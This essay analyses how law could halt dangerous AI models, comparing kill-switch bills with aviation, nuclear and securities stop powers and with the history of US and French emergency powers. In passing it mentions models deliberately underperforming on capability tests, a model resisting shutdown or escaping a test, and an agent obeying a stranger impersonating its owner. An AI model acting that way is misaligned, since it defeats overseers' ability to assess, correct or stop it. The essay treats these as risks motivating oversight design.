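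Perez also surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, meaning that an authority can order a halt, a private party must carry one out, or a developer must build in the means to halt. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean statutes and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

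Most of the seven fall far short of a kill switch. California's act requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the model's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The EU requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to press it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require a suspension.

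The count of forty makes binding rules look somewhat rarer than they are, because it includes thirteen similar American statutes on companion chatbots. Counting those as one would raise the share from 17.5 percent (7 of 40) to 25 percent (7 of 28). Perez also left out laws on activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. In 2023, California needed no AI statute to suspend the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

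### Fast procedures without a declared emergency

American law already has several ways to stop a dangerous activity within a day. None depends on a national emergency or suspends a right.

| Procedure | Time to act | Duration | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Same day, if the evidence is ready | 14 days without notice to the other side, normally extendable once | The other side can ask the judge to lift it, usually on two days' notice |
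| Aircraft grounding | Immediate | No fixed end | Federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days |
| Suspension of trading in a security | Immediate | Up to 10 business days | Petition to the regulator, then a federal appeals court |
| Nuclear safety order | Immediate | Until the operator meets the conditions | Agency hearing, then a federal appeals court |

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn facts show that irreparable harm would happen before that side could be heard. On 22 February 2010, Microsoft asked a court in Virginia to cut off more than 270 internet domains that criminals were using to control a network of infected computers. The judge agreed the same day.

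A judge can therefore act quickly enough in many AI cases, which weakens one objection to the AEGIS draft's requirement that a court approve every stop. But the court also needs a legal ground to act. Microsoft could accuse the criminals of breaking existing law, while a government that feared a dangerous model might have no basis for a complaint if the developer had broken no rule.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground aircraft without a judge's approval. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after a second crash and before anyone had established the cause, but let planes already in the air finish their flights. The order lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved the repair and new pilot training.

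The FAA had the same power when the first 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. It told pilots how to respond to the fault but let other 737 MAXs keep flying for another four months. China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States. The delay came from how American officials read the evidence, which a stronger emergency power would not have changed.

The Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a company's shares when it thinks investors need protection, for instance because the company may have published false information. It once kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Commission could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for provisional orders.

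The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order effective at once if public safety requires it. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about a week after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The first reactor restarted more than two years later. An operator can challenge an order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion" or error instead of adequate evidence. Courts might use that contrast to interpret the same phrase in the FRONTIER Act.

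Aviation and nuclear regulators can act quickly because they already supervise their industries. The FAA certifies every aircraft type, and nuclear inspectors work at the plants. An AI agency with the same legal power but no access to test results would have to start investigating after an emergency had begun.

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can ask a court to stop pollution that endangers the public. If a lawsuit would take too long, the agency can issue its own order, which normally lasts up to 60 days. Congress could likewise require officials to seek a court order against a dangerous AI model whenever there is time.

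### When finding the danger takes longest

An order cannot help until someone knows what to stop. In 2014, alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont chemical plant in Texas, but the operators blamed a familiar fault. Four workers died in the gas release. AI adds a further difficulty because a model can deliberately do badly on tests of its dangerous abilities, as researchers have shown.

Suppose investigators need four days to trace an attack to its source, as OpenAI did after the July intrusion into Hugging Face, and another day to get a court order. Replacing the court with an official who can act in an hour would cut the total from five days to just over four. Finding the source in one day would cut it to two, even with the wait for a court order. Better monitoring and prompt incident reports would therefore save more time than bypassing the court.

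Some harm happens too fast for any official to respond. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. An automatic mechanism at a Chicago exchange paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then began to recover. A regulator could not have ordered that pause in time, but it can require such a mechanism in advance.

Where an AI system handles payments or records, a law could also require a delay before its actions become final. Perez suggests holding certain transfers before they settle and keeping deleted files recoverable. The delay would also slow legitimate transactions, so he would limit it to actions that could do serious damage and allow exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

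### When stopping one computer is not enough

A company can obey a stop order completely without removing the danger, because anyone who has stolen the model's weights can still run it on other computers. Wasil and colleagues therefore wanted the government to ensure that developers protected their weights before building sufficiently capable systems.

Proving that a model has been deleted is also hard. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' faces without proper consent. The order relied on the company's own sworn statement to confirm the deletion. Outsiders cannot easily check such a statement, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

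An AI agent may also depend on several companies at once. A model produces instructions, and an ordinary computer program carries them out by sending an email or placing an order. Perez identifies six places to interrupt this process:

- the model
- the program's connections to tools and outside services
- the server that runs the program
- the servers that run the model
- the processors
- the power supply

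Stopping the model does not cancel instructions it has already given. Shutting down the program's server may achieve little if someone starts the program elsewhere. No binding rule in Perez's survey covers servers, processors or the power supply. Sobel's British amendment would have covered data centres, but it did not become law.

The program also gives officials a way to limit what the model can do. Even a model that resists shutdown cannot send money once the bank has cancelled the program's password, so an official who knows which account to block may not need the developer's help.

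Coordination is harder when many organisations control the machines. After the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, security companies and internet registries worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". In 2011 the US government acted against another malicious program, Coreflood, which had infected about two million computers. A court let officials replace the criminals' control servers and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop the program. Coreflood restarted whenever a machine rebooted, so officials had to keep sending the command.

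Attackers can also exploit the controls used to stop a system. In one documented case, an AI agent deleted its files and shut itself down on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. A law that requires shutdown controls should also require a secure way to check who is using them.

### When the stop does the damage

In July 2013 an engineer parked a crude oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also relied on air brakes that the locomotive kept under pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure slowly fell, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

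Switching off an AI system could be dangerous in the same way. If an agent is balancing the power supply to a city's water plants, shutting it down without a replacement could cut off the water. Chemical plants manage this risk by writing the shutdown sequence in advance and training operators to follow it. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments.

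An official who does not know what depends on a model may hesitate to stop it, or may do more harm by stopping it than the model would have done. Developers and their main customers could prepare a shutdown plan before release and test it in drills. In an emergency, the official could choose a step from the plan instead of inventing one.

### Would a mandatory kill switch help?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the AI Kill Switch Act would work when needed. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes him as saying that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety, and that American developers would lose ground to Chinese ones, which the law would not bind.

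Lieu and his Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, defend the bill on broader grounds. Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Moran wants AI development to continue but says people must keep the ability to control what they build.

Thierer is probably right about a sudden intrusion, because officials may need days to learn which model is responsible. His objection is weaker against the bill's duty to build shutdown controls, since a company could use them without waiting for the government. The duty would also displace little competition over such controls. Perez examined the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

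Thierer cites commercial drones as an example of safety rules holding back an industry. He says American approval requirements delayed them while China came to dominate the market. The example does not apply well to the bill, which would not require a company to get permission before releasing a model. How much the bill held back American developers would depend more on how often officials used the power, and for how long.

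## Do emergency powers stay limited once they are granted?

A power to act within hours is most useful at the start of a crisis, but its critics worry about the months and years afterwards. They expect officials to stretch a vague definition of an emergency, renew the power after the danger has passed, and use it for purposes the legislature never intended, while courts and legislators do little to stop them.

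In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) calls emergency rule a hallmark of authoritarian regimes, because leaders who want to govern by decree are tempted to exploit a crisis or invent one. In many countries, a declaration of emergency lets the head of state suspend constitutional rights. American presidents instead get most of their emergency powers from Congress, so the American record is mainly evidence of how well statutes can limit those powers.

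### Forty-eight national emergencies

In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, as Little recounts on the History channel's website. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, a president must announce a new emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

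The Act does not define an emergency or list the powers that a declaration unlocks. Those powers are in other statutes, and the Federation of American Scientists put their number at 123. Diamond (2026) notes in *One Emergency After Another* that nearly 100 provisions require only a declaration.

According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, 48 emergencies were in force by early 2026, twelve times the number that had alarmed the Senate. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

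The yearly sunset does little to end emergencies because the president can renew one by issuing a notice, without a vote in Congress. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records that a different emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice came late, but the president renewed it anyway.

However, the total exaggerates the abuse. Casey and Wilhelm (2022) found that 37 of the 40 emergencies in force in April 2022 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Presidents mostly use that law to sanction foreign governments, arms dealers and drug traffickers, and Congress would probably have approved many of these sanctions if asked. But the law requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and the Brennan Center describes it as a routine foreign policy tool whose sanctions often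 last for years or decades with little oversight.

President Trump has used emergencies more often than his predecessors, and more often for domestic policy. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term from 1981 to 2025, and Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term, according to The Spokesman-Review. One was an energy emergency, declared on the claim that the country produced too little energy. Diamond points out that the administration used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews while blocking wind farms. Blocking new supply suggests that the administration did not believe there was a shortage.

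### Why Congress almost never ends an emergency

Under the 1976 Act, simple majorities in both houses could end an emergency without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about deportation, the Supreme Court held that Congress can overrule the executive only by passing a measure as it would a law, which includes sending it to the president. A president who wants to keep the emergency can veto the measure, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

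By February 2025, members of Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and Congress had enacted one (Greene, 2025, *National Emergencies Act*). That resolution, which President Biden signed, ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end it himself. In 2019, Congress passed a resolution to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he blocked it with the first veto of his presidency (Sink, 2019, *Trump’s First Veto Blocks the Congressional Resolution to Cancel His Border Emergency*).

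In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, a result that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* called a symbolic victory. If the same 430 members had voted on overriding a veto, 287 would have had to agree:

287 − 219 = 68 votes short.

The outcome depends on whether an emergency continues or ends when Congress cannot agree. If this emergency had needed approval to continue, it would have ended, because only 211 members supported it. A legislature can therefore control a power much better when it must vote to continue the power than when it must vote to stop it.

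### A sanctions law used for tariffs

IEEPA is also the clearest example of a president using an emergency power for a new purpose. In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country. No earlier president had used the law for tariffs in its half-century of existence. Trump changed the rates at will, raising the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent.

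On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Trump in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president "regulate" imports, and the majority held that this word does not include the power to tax them. In a passage that two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts repeated Justice Robert Jackson's warning from the 1952 steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

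The ruling shows that a court can hold a president to the limits of an emergency statute, even on a matter he considers vital. But the government had already collected more than $130 billion, and it imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law is stricter than the first statute, which had almost no limits. It caps the rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it.

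The justices decided what the president could do in an emergency but did not decide whether the trade deficit was one. Trump renewed the emergency declaration the following month. Courts often treat such declarations as political questions that judges should not decide, so they are more likely to enforce a clear list of permitted measures than to reject the declaration itself.

### France moves emergency measures into ordinary law

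France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during attacks that killed 130 people in and around Paris. A 1955 law, written for the Algerian war, let officials search homes without a judge's warrant and confine people to their homes. The emergency could continue beyond twelve days only with parliament's approval. Parliament extended it six times, and it lasted almost two years.

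Police carried out more than 3,200 searches in the first three months, but prosecutors opened only a handful of terrorism investigations as a result. Officials also used the powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism, including environmental activists, whom they confined to their homes during the Paris climate conference. Amnesty International counted 639 orders issued up to May 2017 that barred named people from demonstrations, 574 of them over protests against a labour law.

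The courts slowly corrected some of this. In June 2017 the Constitutional Council struck down the provision that officials had used to keep people away from protests, months after the labour-law protests had ended.

When France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, a new ordinary law kept four of its measures in milder form. Officials could set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict a suspect's movements and search homes. Under the new law, a judge had to authorise each search in advance, and a suspect had to be free to move within at least a whole municipality. Parliament first set the measures to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them, and made them permanent in July 2021.

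Critics see this as proof that emergency powers outlive the emergency. The ordinary law was also an improvement on renewing the emergency indefinitely, because it restored the role of judges and set narrower conditions. Similarly, if ministers first halt AI models under a general emergency statute, their improvised methods may become the basis for the permanent law, including methods that legislators would have rejected outside an emergency.

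### The pandemic in Michigan and Pennsylvania

Michigan had two emergency laws when Covid-19 arrived. A 1976 law required the legislature to approve any emergency lasting more than 28 days, but a 1945 law set no time limit. When the legislature refused to extend the emergency beyond 30 April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued to use emergency powers, relying partly on the 1945 law. She issued nearly 200 executive orders in all, according to the Mackinac Center, a think tank whose lawyers helped bring a case against her.

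In October 2020 Michigan's Supreme Court struck down the 1945 law by four votes to three because it gave the governor too much of the legislature's power with too little guidance. Whitmer's administration then used public-health law to restore some of the rules. The time limit in the 1976 law had been useless as long as officials could choose an older law without one, which is a strong argument for an exclusivity clause in any AI statute.

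Pennsylvania's legislature tried to end the governor's Covid-19 emergency with a resolution it did not send him to sign. The state's Supreme Court rejected the resolution in July 2020, for much the same reason as in *Chadha*. The legislature then proposed constitutional amendments, which voters approved in May 2021 by about 52 percent to 48. An emergency now lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one without the governor's agreement. It soon used that power to end the Covid-19 emergency.

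*Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) argues that reforms limiting governors' emergency powers went too far. Governors in sixteen states, home to about 43 percent of Americans, lost some of these powers. Schwab, formerly Pennsylvania's general counsel, knows the subject from the governor's side. He accepts that many of the legislators' concerns were justified but says partisanship drove much of the reaction. Fourteen states forbade governors to change gun rules in an emergency, although no governor had tried to.

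Schwab's practical objection is that many state legislatures meet for only part of the year. He imagines tornadoes in Kentucky that damage a dam above thousands of homes. Under a 2021 law, the governor's emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the legislature returns and extends them, and without a declaration the state's response and federal aid would stall. He would instead have the legislature convene automatically, require fuller reports from the governor, and let legislators change particular orders without ending the whole emergency.

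Automatic sessions resolve much of his own objection to deadlines. If legislators already have to meet in the second week, a vote in the third should not endanger the people below the dam.

### Do stronger emergency powers save lives?

The American and French cases could be unusual, so comparisons across many countries are useful. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored constitutions by how easily the government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains. They then compared the scores with deaths from natural disasters and measures of human rights, allowing for the severity of each disaster.

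Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. They had not expected this, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier.

An earlier study of terrorism found that repression generally increased after a government declared a state of emergency. Countries already under one were also more likely to suffer further attacks.

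Neither study can prove that the powers caused the harm. A country with weak institutions may write a strong emergency clause and also build poor flood defences, and a government may declare an emergency because it expects more attacks. The studies also concern constitutional powers over a whole country. They give good reason not to assume that more power brings more safety, but they provide little evidence about an agency that can withdraw one product.

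### Can law control an emergency at all?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that law cannot limit emergency powers in advance, because no rule can describe an extreme emergency or list what might be needed to end it. Somebody must therefore decide without a rule. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, after a decree issued that February, following the Reichstag fire, had suspended basic rights. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

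Schmitt was right that legislators cannot foresee every danger. California's SB 53, for example, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. But a statute can settle in advance who decides, how long the decision lasts and who reviews it.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reach a milder conclusion in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), arguing that judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency because it knows more and acts faster. Governments weigh security against liberty in normal times too, and Posner and Vermeule see no reason to expect them to do it much worse in a crisis. They also doubt that emergency powers only ever grow. The pandemic gives this view some support, since democracies generally lifted their lockdowns as the danger receded.

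Posner and Vermeule's case is weaker for AI, because the developer usually knows more about a model than the government does, as the Pentagon's mistake about Claude showed. They also rely on elections and public opinion to restrain the executive, which may do little to protect one unpopular company.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposes emergency powers that become harder to extend over time. A president could act alone for a week or two, after which a majority in Congress could extend the emergency for two months. Each further two-month extension would require a larger vote, rising to 60, 70 and finally 80 percent, so a minority of just over a fifth could eventually end the emergency.

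France shows the limits of this method. Its National Assembly approved the first extension of the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6, and another, after the July 2016 attack in Nice, by 489 to 26. Both majorities exceed Ackerman's highest requirement. A rising threshold works well against an emergency that has become controversial, but it does not protect people whom nearly every legislator is willing to restrict.

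Oren Gross's more radical proposal in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) is that officials who believe the law prevents them from averting a disaster should break it openly, admit what they did and let the public judge them. Parliament might then protect them from lawsuits, or prosecutors might charge them. For example, a minister could shut down, without legal authority, a data centre that was the source of attacks on hospitals, and resign if the country disapproved. Gross hopes this would keep dangerous exceptions out of the statute book.

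The plan works only if officials are honest about what they did and the public is willing to punish them. Neither is certain. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic, for example, was never published. The risk of prison might also make a conscientious official hesitate too long, while a reckless one with powerful friends might expect a pardon.

David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that officials should stay within the law throughout an emergency. Legislators, ministers and judges can together design procedures for it, such as a specialist tribunal that can see secret evidence. He warns against "grey holes", in which a person has some procedural rights but too few to affect the result. He considers these worse than no rights at all, because they make an arbitrary decision look lawful.

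A stop order with a stated trigger and prompt court review fits Dyzenhaus's approach best, but his warning applies to the details. A developer might get a hearing before an officer the minister chose, see only a summary of the evidence, and have no access to a judge until the order had nearly expired. Each step would look like a safeguard, but the developer might still have no real chance of changing the decision.

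### Governors and an AI emergency

State governors could probably declare an AI emergency today. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in October 2026 that many state laws count any "man-made" event that threatens life or property as a disaster. A declaration often lets the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property. Cato accepts that a real AI disaster might require emergency powers, but it fears that public alarm will lead officials to claim them before anything has happened. It wants legislators to set limits in advance.

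Under its proposals, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings to declare an emergency. A company's internal warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny. The findings might come from a technical body independent of the company, and might have to show a particular kind of incident, such as AI disrupting the power grid. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list the powers available in an AI incident and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as taking property.

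The list of powers is probably the most valuable part, because the tariff case shows that judges will enforce such a list. The rule on evidence needs more care, because when a model escapes from a test, the developer's engineers may be the only people who know about it for several days. A state could let the governor act on their warning for 48 hours while independent experts check it.

The legislature can vote within 14 days only if it can meet, and an attack that cut power and communications could prevent that. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) examines little-known provisions that might help. Thirty-five state constitutions contain versions of a Cold War clause, drafted by the federal government, on keeping state government running after a catastrophe.

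Legislatures have rarely used these clauses, so courts have not settled which events trigger them or what they allow. Versions that refer to an "enemy attack" might not cover AI agents that no enemy sent. Frazier wants scholars to start working out what the clauses mean now and hopes that states will amend them before they are needed.

States can also make it easier for legislators to return to session. In 2022 Idaho's voters let legislative leaders call a special session when 60 percent of the members of each chamber ask for one in writing. Voters in Arkansas and Kentucky rejected similar proposals.

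### How much of this applies to a stop order?

A lockdown restricts millions of people, most of whom cannot afford a lawyer. A stop order confined to named models directly affects one developer, who can usually sue at once. Officials cannot use such an order to ban a demonstration or tax imports. A well-drafted law on stop orders would therefore rule out much of the worst abuse in the American and French cases.

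The closest precedent under IEEPA is Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in August 2020, when he declared that the app's Chinese ownership threatened national security. Federal judges blocked the ban before it took full effect, because Congress had excluded personal communications and "informational materials" from IEEPA. The order named a single product, its owner and users had strong reasons to sue, and the statute contained a limit that judges could apply.

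But a narrow power is easier to use against an enemy. Justice Jackson warned in 1949 that officials act most arbitrarily when they can choose the few people a law applies to, because they escape the anger that a general rule would cause. A president who closed every AI service would anger millions of users, but one who halted the model of a company that had criticised him might face opposition only from that company, while its rivals gained customers.

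Time limits can also fail to end a narrow order. In May 2025 the US Energy Department ordered a coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before it was due to close. The department issued the order under the Federal Power Act, an ordinary regulatory law, and the order could last no more than 90 days. The department renewed it in August and again in November. The FRONTIER Act's final orders would have the same 90-day limit, and the official who issued them could renew them.

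Requiring new findings for each renewal helps only if someone other than the official who issued the order checks them, as the Supreme Court did with the Securities and Exchange Commission's repeated trading suspensions. A president's yearly renewals of an emergency rarely face such a check. Officials have a reason to defend their own orders, so a judge should decide whether the evidence supports extending an order for another 90 days.

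A vote in the legislature works well for a state-wide emergency but would be a poor substitute here. Legislators are badly placed to assess test results for a single model, and the developer and its competitors would lobby them. Congress could instead require reports on every order and vote regularly on whether the power itself should continue.

The trigger for emergency powers matters most when a judge can compare it with facts. In 2025 Trump took control of Oregon's National Guard under a law that allows this only in listed situations, such as rebellion. Diamond reports that a judge Trump had appointed blocked the move, finding his decision "simply untethered to facts". If the law had required only that the president see an emergency, the judge would have had much less to examine. For AI, a finding that a model took over a copy of a water plant's controls is easier to check than a finding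 that it endangers national security.

A sunset on the whole statute is less reliable. France's parliament used its deadline to make the measures permanent, although it had to debate them first. A statute can also lapse by accident. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress failed to renew it, although members of both parties supported it. Congress revived it temporarily six weeks later. If a law on stop orders lapsed in the same way during an attack, officials would have to improvise again.
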